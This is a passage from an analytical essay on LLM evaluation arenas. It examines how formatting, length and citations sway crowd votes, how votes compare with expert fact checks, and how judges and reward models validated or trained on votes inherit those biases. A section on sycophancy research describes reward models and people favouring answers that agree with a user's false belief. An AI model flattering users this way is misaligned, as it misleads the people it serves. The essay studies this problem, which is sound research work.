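| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

A 19% increase in odds raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 54.3%, since odds of 1.19 to 1 are a chance of 1.19/2.19. A model that would otherwise win 70% of the time would win 73.5%. On Compar:IA's rating scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, the advantage equals 400 × ln(1.19)/ln(10), or about 30 points. The 11% estimate equals about 18 points and raises the chance of winning an even match to 52.6%.

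The estimates shrink because the features usually occur together. An answer with many bold phrases tends to be long and to have headers and lists too, so when bold text is the only feature in the calculation, its estimate includes the effects of everything that accompanies it. The final step used somewhat fewer votes because some answers lacked a language measurement, but this doesn't explain the drop. On that smaller set of votes, the estimate for bold text was 20.4% when controlling only for the other formatting.

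In the full calculation, length went with 8.3% higher odds. This figure is not comparable to the 28% from 2024, because LMSYS measured the difference in length relative to the total, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference. Their full calculation also includes the share of different words in an answer, which falls as the answer gets longer and so takes over part of the length effect. Before they added the language measures, length had the largest weight.

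The influence of length also depended on how long the answers already were. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. This is plausible even if voters care only about content, because a second paragraph often adds something the first left out, while a tenth may add very little.

Among the language measures, variety of vocabulary stood out. An answer one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds of winning. The researchers measured variety as the average share of different words in a 50-word window moved through the text, which avoids penalising long answers. The result held up with another measure of variety (12.7%), without common French function words such as articles (11.7%), and without capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names (13.3%). This may not be a matter of style, because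 an answer that uses specific technical terms in place of generalities also has a more varied vocabulary and may contain more information.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. When people voted after a single exchange, as they did in 89% of battles, one standard deviation more bold text went with 30.1% higher odds. When they voted after two or more exchanges, it went with 7.4%. With length and language included, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The link with varied vocabulary hardly changed, from 16.2% to 13.7%. (These calculations limit the influence of extreme differences, so the figures don't average out to those in the table.)

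Bold text may influence voters as a first impression, then matter less once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up question or a correction. But voters choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different tasks or read more carefully. Zilinskas and colleagues found nearly the same pattern after letting the effect of formatting vary by subject, so subject probably doesn't explain it, but the other explanations remain possible.

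The link between bold text and winning was otherwise fairly general, and was positive in all 14 subjects with enough votes, from education to politics, and in eight of nine types of task. The exception was translation, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The sorting into tasks also relied on untested keyword rules. Because the dataset has no user identifiers, the researchers couldn't account for people who voted many times, so their margins of error may be too narrow.

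### Length and waiting time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena with a different set-up, in which registered users chat with a model of their choice and the site occasionally offers them a comparison. If they accept, they see an answer from their current model next to one from a rival, with the models' names hidden, and the conversation continues with the winner. The comparisons therefore arise in conversations people were already having. About 89% of the users had been to college, an unusually high share.

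Voters favoured long answers too. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Ties presumably make up the rest. A gap of 2,000 tokens is extreme, about three times the length of a typical Compar:IA answer. The figures also don't adjust for which model wrote the answer, so if stronger models write more, some of the advantage comes from their strength.

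Scale AI controls for length, the number of formatting elements, and the time an answer takes to load. Slower answers won more often, all else equal. The company suspects that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the link. Applying all three controls moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

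OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often returned plain text without headers or bold type through the interface that Scale AI used. Scale AI could have asked for formatting in the prompt but showed the answers as they came. Controlling for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. Controlling for length alone lowered it to tenth, and controlling for loading time alone lowered it to eleventh. With all three controls it stayed ninth, so an unchanged rank can hide large corrections that cancel out.

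This is also one of the better examples of presentation affecting a model's rank independently of its knowledge, because one more sentence in the prompt might have produced the missing formatting. Still, a voter may have had a good reason to prefer the formatted answer, since plain text can be harder to read regardless of why the model produced it.

### A dataset in which length didn't matter

Human votes don't always favour length. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words and had nearly the same number of different words (37.8 and 37.7). When GPT-3.5 judged instead, the answers it preferred were slightly shorter than those it rejected.

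One possible reason is that the researchers kept the answers short, at no more than 128 tokens. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and Aji's crowd raters clearly preferred correct answers of 100 words to correct answers of 50, and in the Compar:IA data extra length mattered most among the shorter answers. A more important reason may be that the same model wrote both answers in each pair. Two attempts by one model at the same prompt probably differ less in length and thoroughness than answers from two different models. The workers also had guidelines telling them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, while arena visitors get no criteria.

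Bansal and colleagues caution that their result doesn't mean people are indifferent to length in general. The averages could also be equal because workers liked longer answers to some prompts and shorter ones to others. Still, the dataset shows that having people compare two answers doesn't always produce a preference for length.

### Do corrected rankings match capability better?

Style control can change a ranking a great deal. In the Compar:IA study, controlling for formatting moved Mistral Large from third place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Controlling for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, which uses different data and its own form of style control, turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

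Many people would find the controlled version of that leaderboard more believable because they expect GPT-5.3 to be near the top, but that expectation comes from other rankings and general reputation, so it's weak evidence that the correction works. Some of the controlled rankings are also surprising, since Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stays fourth while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from 15th to 27th.

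For a better test, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven measures that don't depend on anyone's preferences. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests. The others cover graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), a regularly updated mix of questions (LiveBench), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) and programming (SciCode and Aider Polyglot). If voters' taste for formatting distorts the ranking, removing it should bring the order of the models closer to their order on these tests. The table gives the rank correlations:

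| Benchmark | Models | Raw votes | Formatting controlled | Formatting, length and language controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
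| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered all seven correlations, mostly by a few hundredths. None of the changes is conclusive, because each margin of error includes zero. For the Epoch index, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.079 to +0.054.

All seven results point toward the correction making the ranking worse, but they count for much less than seven separate tests because they come from the same votes and the same correction, and many of the same models appear in several rows. Seven independent results would all point the same way by chance only once in 64 times, but that figure doesn't apply here.

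The comparison is more useful for showing how large the benefit could be. On the two benchmarks with the most models, the correction is unlikely to bring an improvement of more than about 0.05. But this limit applies only to models on both lists. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest in the examples from the public leaderboard, are missing from the Epoch comparison, so the correction may have helped or harmed their ranks without affecting these figures.

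Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with four from Arena, two of them style-controlled. Controlling for formatting raised all four correlations by 0.008 to 0.072, but again none of the changes was conclusive. Higher agreement with Arena would help someone who wants consistent rankings across arenas, but it would not show that the models are in the right order, because visitors to Arena and Compar:IA may share the same preferences.

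### Is style a bias or part of a good answer?

Style control removes a bias if formatting wins votes regardless of what an answer says. But if good answers also tend to be well organised and complete, it discounts part of what makes them good, and so corrects too much.

Formatting may also make answers more useful to readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies on learning materials, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had read. Those studies looked at learners, not voters, but someone who asks a chatbot to explain something may well benefit in the same way. In the Compar:IA data, the correlation between how much formatting a model used and its rating was 0.60 before style control and 0.46 after.

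The benchmark comparison can't settle the question, even with more data. Suppose voters are swayed by bold text, and the most capable models happen to use the most of it. The raw ranking would then follow capability partly by luck, and removing the bias would lower its correlation with the benchmarks, even though voters had been choosing answers for a bad reason.

An experiment would be more informative. An arena could show some voters an answer with headers and bold text and others the same words as plain text, then compare how often each version wins. LMSYS announced randomised trials in 2024, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending this experiment to arenas. Length is harder to test because lengthening an answer also changes what it says. Wu and Aji's short answers, for example, contained less information than their long ones. A fair test would need one long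 version padded with repetition and another that adds useful detail.

Even a perfect correction for length and formatting would not correct for factual errors. These three arenas' controls don't measure whether an answer is true or how confident it sounds. If a false answer has the same length and formatting as a true one, the style terms are all zero and the vote counts in full. Developers who validate a judge on style-controlled votes avoid rewarding it for preferring long answers, but they still can't tell whether it detects mistakes that the voters missed.

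Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and corrected rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation. Comparing a judge with both rankings would also help validate it. A judge that matches the raw ranking much better than the corrected one probably rewards length and formatting about as much as voters do. Developers would want to know this whether or not they consider it a fault.

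## How well do crowd votes match expert fact checks?

Finding out how often a missed factual error decides a vote requires checking the facts in the same pairs of answers that voters compared and seeing which votes still look right. Few researchers have done this. In their studies, agreement between voters and experts ranged from less than half to 83%, but much of that range probably comes from differences in the models, experts and votes they chose.

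### Rereading arena votes

Arena's founders checked their own site first. Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Meta's Llama-2-13B or OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-Turbo. They mention 160 battles, probably for each pair of models rather than in total, judging by their percentages. The experts were UC Berkeley graduate students who didn't know which model had written which answer. They had to check the facts carefully with search engines and similar resources, which took three to five minutes per battle. GPT-4 judged the same battles.

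| Who is compared | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Voters and GPT-4 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Expert 1 and GPT-4 | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| Expert 2 and GPT-4 | 78.5% | 79.3% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They put the gap between voters and experts at 5 to 10 points and attributed most of it to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, but they don't report how often such an error decided the vote. The gap also varied more than their summary suggests. It was 12 to 17 points in the Llama battles, but in the GPT-3.5 battles, voters agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did.

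The experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts without a single right answer. In one battle, a user asked a multiple-choice question about plant life cycles. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama-2-13B also explained it, so checking the facts doesn't determine which response is better.

Agreement was also easy to reach, because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than both opponents. Expert 1 preferred it in 89.4% of the Llama battles and 82.5% of the GPT-3.5 battles, and expert 2 preferred it in 86.9% and 89.4%, respectively. If none of these verdicts were ties, always picking GPT-4-Turbo would have matched the experts in 82.5% to 89.4% of battles, which is more often than the voters did in each of the four comparisons.

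Cohen's kappa makes the same point. With a voter who favours GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and an expert who favours it 89.4% of the time, chance agreement is 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%. The voters' actual agreement with expert 1 was 72.8%, slightly below chance. The table gives kappa for all the human pairings, again assuming no ties:

| Who is compared | Llama-2-13B battles | GPT-3.5-Turbo battles |
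|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| Voters and expert 2 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| The two experts | 0.51 | 0.16 |

These values are rough, because a few changed verdicts would shift them substantially and Chiang and colleagues don't say how they treated ties. But they give little support to the claim that voters can tell which individual answers are better. Voters did pick the same overall winner as the experts, though by a smaller margin, preferring GPT-4-Turbo in 81% and 76% of battles. That is enough to rank a strong model above a weak one, but it is much weaker evidence for ranking two models of nearly equal strength, the pairs on which the site deliberately concentrates its votes.

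A lower figure comes from Search Arena, a section of the same site for models that search the web and cite what they find. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had three experts look at 100 samples. With ties excluded, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, against 50% for random choices. The researchers don't say in the main text who the experts were, whether they looked anything up or how often they agreed with each other. They wanted to check that users weren't voting at random, and the result supports that. The margin of error for 100 samples is about nine points either way, and dropping ties makes it wider.

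The 32% disagreement rate would be the users' error rate only if the experts were always right. If every battle had a better answer, and users and experts each picked it 80% of the time with unrelated errors, both would be right on 64% of battles and both wrong on 4%. They would then also agree on 68% of battles.

Some of the disagreement may not involve errors. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what it was for, and they don't treat the preferred answer as objectively correct. They classified only 19.3% of the prompts on Search Arena as asking for a single fact. The others asked for things like recommendations, analysis or instructions. The models were also probably closer in strength than those in the earlier check. One of the better ones, a version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro, won about 64% of its battles on average.

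Surge AI, a company that sells expert annotation, reports by far the lowest agreement with crowd votes. In a blog post attacking LMArena, the company wrote that it had analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding free votes worthless, and Arena's founders had an interest in finding them sound.

The post gives two examples of winning answers that contained false claims. One said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. The other put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. These examples show that voters sometimes choose a false answer over a true one, but Surge AI selected them, so they can't show how often this happens.

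The 52% figure can't show that either without more detail about the method. Surge AI doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, when visitors cast them or which models wrote the answers. The post also leaves out who reviewed the votes, whether the reviewers looked anything up, whether they knew how the visitor had voted, and how they handled ties. If the sample was random and contained no ties, agreement was 48%, about what would be expected by chance. If a tie counted as a mismatch whenever the other person had picked a winner, 48% is weaker evidence against the votes, since the mostly graduate-student raters in the 2023 MT-Bench study agreed with each other only 63% to 67% of the time on that basis. If Surge AI selected votes on factual questions or votes that seemed suspicious, the figure doesn't apply to the rest.

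The company also claims that voters skim for two seconds before they click, and that the cake-pan answer won because it looked more confident. It offers no reading-time measurements and no evidence of why the voter chose that answer.

### Which errors get past people

Search Arena's citations are more informative about what voters overlooked, which agreement rates don't show. A citation makes an answer look checked, but readers have to open the source to find out whether it supports the claim.

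Miroyan and colleagues applied style control to length and the number of citations. The weight for citations was 0.209, or about 23% higher odds of winning for each normalised unit of difference. The weight for length was 0.334, or about 40% higher odds. It fell to 0.156 on prompts that asked for a single fact, so people seem to want less padding when they have a precise question.

The researchers then checked the citations in about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims and classified the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win (a weight of 0.29), but answers with more irrelevant citations had almost the same advantage (0.27). Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

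Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. That is the most natural reading, but the evidence is correlational. Answers with many citations may also be more thorough, and voters may have rewarded the thoroughness. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false. The category includes citations to loosely related sources and citations for claims that go slightly beyond what the source states. The result does show that a developer can't use these votes to test whether a model cites its sources properly, because the votes barely separate supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

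Voters sometimes have good reasons to prefer sources that seem less reliable. Answers that cited Wikipedia did somewhat worse, with a weight of −0.071, while those citing technology sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better. When the researchers read some of the rejected answers, they found that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. For a question about sports news, the preferred answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

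One experiment in the same paper suggests that voters reward information even when they can't see citations. In Arena's ordinary text section, the researchers compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, hiding the citations. Over 544 battles there was no clear winner, and 45% ended in a tie. But on prompts that asked for a single fact, voters preferred the version that had searched, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 80 times. This is encouraging, but searching also gives an answer more exact names, dates and numbers, which voters may like whether or not they are right.

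*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), a study of programmers, comes closer to measuring missed errors directly. The researchers gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Two of them checked ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted human answers and consulting documentation, tutorials and blog posts. This took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer. As in the study by Hosking and colleagues, the researchers' own marks served as the standard. In a trial on 20 answers, the two researchers reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83.

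ChatGPT gave incorrect information in 52% of the answers. More than half of the incorrect answers contained a conceptual error, in which ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. The standard was strict, since one wrong statement made the whole answer incorrect. The sample also deliberately included many obscure questions, and the error rate was 58% for the least viewed questions, compared with 45% for the most viewed. The 52% figure applies only to GPT-3.5, which the free version of ChatGPT used at the time.

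Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with the human ones. The study used eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Participants had 20 minutes and could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. Both answers appeared in the same visual format. Participants rated the correctness of each answer before saying which they preferred, so the task drew their attention to errors in a way that an arena vote doesn't.

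Participants failed to recognise an incorrect answer 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. They therefore chose an incorrect ChatGPT answer over the human one in about 27% of all comparisons (0.35 × 0.77).

The 77% is less bad than it sounds, because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. If correctness had played no part in people's choices, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would still have been wrong. With only 56 comparisons in total, the difference between 63% and 77% may be due to chance. Participants also noticed a large difference in correctness, rating the human answers 4.41 out of 5 on average and ChatGPT's 3.21.

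Seven participants said they missed errors because of ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Yet participants who said they knew a topic well didn't overlook significantly fewer errors, although the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

Participants finished about five questions each, spending about four minutes on each one. The Berkeley experts who checked the Arena votes had about the same amount of time. Programming answers may be harder to verify than typical Arena answers, but people who could run the code still missed 39% of incorrect answers, so the Berkeley experts probably missed some errors too. Even so, expert verdicts reached that quickly are better evidence than casual votes.

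### When the experts are specialists

Graduate students with a search engine can check a date or a quotation, but they may not know that a piece of diet advice is dangerous for someone with diabetes. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten registered dietitians with an average of 10 years of experience and ten clinical psychologists with an average of 15. Each group compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo to 25 questions in its own field. Ten laypeople per field, hired through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, judged the same pairs, as did GPT-4.

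| Who is compared | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 75% | 72% |
| Specialists and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists and GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Laypeople and GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Laypeople and GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

In both fields, GPT-4 agreed with laypeople more often than with specialists. A developer who validated this judge on lay preferences would have measured 80% agreement and missed most of its disagreement with the specialists. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this happens because developers tune most models on laypeople's preferences.

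The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Every rate involving GPT-4 is a multiple of 4%, as one would expect if the researchers compared the judge with a single group verdict on each of the 25 questions. In that case, the difference between 80% and 64% is four questions, and the benefit of telling GPT-4 to act as an expert is one question. The paper reports that the differences between laypeople and specialists are highly significant (p < 0.0001), but gaps of this size could not produce that result with only 25 questions.

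The study also does not report how often the laypeople agreed with the specialists, which is the figure needed to assess crowd votes. The published rates allow a wide range. In dietetics, the laypeople disagreed with GPT-4 on 20% of verdicts, and the specialists disagreed with it on 36%. The two groups agreed with each other on 84% of verdicts if these disagreements overlapped as much as possible, and on only 44% if they never overlapped.

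In their written comments, the specialists rejected some answers for errors that GPT-4 didn't mention. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer didn't warn a person with diabetes about the ketogenic diet. GPT-4's explanations mostly praised the answers as comprehensive and repeated details from them.

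But besides checking facts, the specialists liked answers that were warm, easy to follow and clear about when to see a professional, and some preferred the shorter of two answers. One psychologist explained that too much information could worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A layperson can therefore disagree with a specialist's verdict without having overlooked an error.

These results seem to conflict with those from Arena, where GPT-4 agreed with voters 75.6% of the time and with the fact-checking experts slightly more often, 76% to 81%. However, the Arena differences are small enough to be due to chance. The experts' tasks also differed. Arena's experts checked general answers against a search engine, which GPT-4 can partly do from memory, while judging what a patient should hear takes clinical experience. Whether crowd votes make a judge look better or worse than it is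 may therefore depend on the subject.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

It is tempting to average these studies into one estimate of how reliable votes are. Setting them side by side shows why that wouldn't work:

| Study | Experts | What they could look up | Answers compared | Ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Graduate students | Search engines and other outside sources | GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models | Not stated | Voters and experts agree on 73–83% |
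| Miroyan and colleagues | Three, not described in the main text | Not stated in the main text | Models with web search | Excluded | Users and experts agree on 68% |
| Surge AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Reviewers dispute 52% of votes |
| Kabir and colleagues | The researchers | Accepted answers, documentation, tutorials | ChatGPT and human programmers | Participants chose one answer | Participants overlook 39% of incorrect answers |
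| Szymanski and colleagues | Dietitians and psychologists | Not stated | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo | Raters chose one answer | Specialists and GPT-4 agree on 60–64% |

Only the first three rows compare arena votes with expert verdicts. Kabir and colleagues measured how often people miss an error when they are looking for one, and the last row doesn't involve voters.

Even the arena figures come from different mixtures of battles. Suppose voters match the experts on 95% of battles between a strong and a weak model, and on 65% of battles between two similar ones. The same voters, voting just as carefully, would agree with the experts 89% of the time if 80% of the battles were lopsided, but 71% of the time if only 20% were. The treatment of ties and the share of prompts with a checkable answer can also change the figure.

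A fair comparison would have crowd voters and experts judge the same randomly chosen battles, with the same question and the same options for ties, and without seeing each other's verdicts. It would report results separately for close and lopsided pairs of models, and for prompts with and without a checkable answer. Each battle would need at least two experts, so that agreement between voters and experts could be compared with agreement between experts.

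The experts should also say both which answer they prefer and which contains more errors. Otherwise, when they disagree with the crowd, researchers can't tell whether the crowd missed a mistake or has different tastes. The experts in these studies usually had more knowledge, more time and better sources than the crowd, so researchers would have to vary these separately, for instance by giving some crowd raters a search engine and five minutes per comparison, and giving some experts neither. SciArena recruits voters who know the field to judge answers to questions about scientific papers, but this doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from checking the answers.

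Finally, the study should record which answers win the disputed votes, to show whether voters' mistakes are random or favour longer and more confident answers. None of the arena comparisons reports this breakdown.

Such a study wouldn't take especially long. About 800 battles would give an agreement rate accurate to within three percentage points. If two experts each spent four minutes checking every battle, they would need about 107 hours in total, half the time that Kabir and colleagues spent on ChatGPT's programming answers.

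## Does a judge validated on such votes inherit their biases?

Suppose a developer has to choose between two judges and compares their verdicts with crowd votes on 100 pairs of answers, each with one accurate and one inaccurate answer. The accurate answer has the better style in 60 pairs, and the inaccurate answer does in the other 40. The crowd picks the accurate answer 90% of the time when it has the better style, but only 40% of the time when it doesn't. One judge always picks the accurate answer, and the other always picks the one with the better style.

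| | Accurate picks when accuracy and style go together (60 pairs) | Accurate picks when they conflict (40 pairs) | Correct in total | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 54 | 16 | 70 | – |
| Judge that is always right | 60 | 40 | 100 | 54 + 16 = 70 |
| Judge that looks only at style | 60 | 0 | 60 | 54 + 24 = 78 |

The developer would keep the judge that looks only at style because it agrees with the crowd on eight more pairs, even though it picks the accurate answer less often than the crowd does.

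Both judges give the same verdict when accuracy and style go together, so only the 40 conflicts can separate them. The style judge agrees with the crowd more often whenever the crowd picks the inaccurate answer in more than half of these conflicts. If the crowd picked it in only 45% of them, the perfect judge would agree with the crowd on 76 pairs and the style judge on 72. A four-pair lead could easily be luck, and it doesn't reflect the 40-percentage-point gap in the judges' accuracy.

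These numbers are invented, but such a crowd is plausible, since Wu and Aji's crowd raters slightly favoured long answers with several major errors over short correct ones. It is less clear how often accuracy and style conflict in ordinary use.

In the example, the bias reaches the judge because the developer selects a judge for its agreement with the votes. Developers can also pass the bias on directly by training a judge on votes. A judge may also have biases that the voters don't share. Better votes would reveal those biases but not remove them.

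### Training a judge on votes

Reward models usually learn to predict votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the scores of the two answers. Imagine a reward model that detects accuracy and style perfectly, and that adds wₐ to an answer's score for being accurate and wₛ for being better styled. To predict the votes in the example, it needs

wₐ + wₛ = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 when accuracy and style go together, and

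wₐ − wₛ = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 when they conflict.

The solution is wₐ = 0.90 and wₛ = 1.30. The model gives accuracy a positive weight but style a larger one, so it scores the better styled answer higher in all 100 pairs. It therefore makes the same choices as the style judge in the table, even though it can detect every inaccurate answer.

The model's verdicts are also more one-sided than the votes it learned from. The crowd picked the accurate answer in 16 of the 40 conflicts, but the model never does. This happens only if the model has to name a winner. If it reports probabilities instead, it gives the accurate answers 40% of the probability, which makes it only as biased as the crowd.

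In July 2026 Arena introduced a reward model of this kind to stand in for its own voters. The system, called AutoEval, gives a new model a provisional score in under an hour, while human votes take days. Arena trained the reward model on millions of votes from the site. Scoring a new model then takes four steps:

1. Arena samples prompts and answers from its live battles.
2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answer replaces one of the original two.
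3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the gap into a probability that the new model wins.
4. Arena combines these machine votes with the human votes on other models and calculates a score with its usual ranking method.

Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

AutoEval seems to predict votes very well. Arena trained a version on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The rank correlation between its scores and those from human votes was above 0.98. In comparisons among more than 40 models, it picked the higher-ranked of two models over 90% of the time when their scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was above 15. A 10-point lead on the chess scale means an expected score of 51.4%, so AutoEval can detect quite small differences in what voters like.

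Arena also reports that the reward model predicts individual votes 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 and GPT-5 do as judges. It doesn't give the agreement rates or say whether the figure is in percentage points. Arena attributes the difference to general judges struggling to choose when neither answer is clearly better, which is often the case because the competing models are now strong, while the reward model still captures what people prefer.

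That may be right, but the same advantage would appear if the general judges sometimes noticed errors that voters missed. In the worked example, the style judge predicts votes eight points better than the perfect judge. The rank correlation can't rule this out, because a reward model that overlooks the same errors as the voters will reproduce their ranking more closely than one that catches them. For text, Arena reports only checks against votes, which are the right test for a tool that forecasts Arena scores but don't measure accuracy. To measure accuracy, someone would have to check the facts in the pairs on which the reward model and a general judge disagree.

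### Agreeable answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence that people and reward models can both prefer false answers. It studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. The researchers began with 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public collection of crowd votes that Anthropic uses to train its models. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then estimated how well each feature predicted the vote.

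Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. But the votes also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. GPT-4 labelled which answers were truthful, so the analysis would miss any error that GPT-4 missed.

In a second experiment, the researchers knew which answers were wrong. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had an agreeable answer that argued for the misconception, a bare correction, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The judge was the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human votes on helpfulness.

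This reward model scored the agreeable answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. That figure probably overstates its bias toward agreement, because a bare correction is also short and unhelpful. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher than the agreeable answer. But for the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the reward model still scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. Those answers were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

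Crowd workers also compared the agreeable answers with the explained corrections, with five workers judging each pair. They too tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't use the internet, so the result applies to people who judge by reading alone. None of them had stated the misconception, so those who preferred the agreeable answer weren't rewarding it for flattering them. They may have found a well-argued falsehood convincing.

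The people and the reward model failed on similar cases, as we would expect if the model had learned from votes like theirs. This doesn't prove that it did, because a model that can't identify a claim as false could make the same mistake without training on any votes. The hardest misconceptions were by definition those on which Claude 2 was least reliable.

Failure to detect falsehoods can't be the whole explanation, though. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with the user, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used the reward model to select the best. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge would have selected an answer that corrected the user about 75% of the time, but the reward model did so only about 25% of the time. When the researchers began the conversation with a user's request for truthful answers, the same reward model selected more truthful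 answers on average. It could evidently detect some of the falsehoods but gave them too little weight unless the user had asked for the truth.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that this bias is less consistent than Sharma and colleagues' results might imply. It analyzed votes from Arena, hh-rlhf and Community Alignment, using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So a judge trained on such votes won't necessarily learn to flatter, and how much it does probably depends on the topics and raters in the data.

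### Choosing a judge by agreement

General judges such as GPT-5 don't need training on the votes developers use to check them. But if a developer tries several models and prompts and keeps whichever agrees with people most, the votes still influence the choice. LMSYS chose GPT-4-Turbo as the judge for Arena-Hard partly in this way.

In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert moved its verdicts slightly closer to the specialists' and further from the laypeople's, in both dietetics and mental health. A developer validating the judge only on lay votes would have dropped the instruction. The changes were too small to establish how common this problem is.

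In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested judges on a much larger scale, running 50 freely available models on several sets of human preferences, including arena votes. On the arena votes, the judges' average agreement rate was 56.6% from a single reading and 61.6% when the researchers averaged the verdicts from both orders of the answers. They also scored how well answer length predicts the votes, at 0.59. This score seems to work like an agreement rate, since on another of their benchmarks it matches the accuracy of always picking the shorter answer.

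If so, a rule that compares two word counts would match arena votes about as often as the average judge in this group. The judges may have considered more than length, and stronger judges may do better, but agreement of around 60% is no evidence that a judge has understood the answers.

### Correcting a judge until it matches the votes

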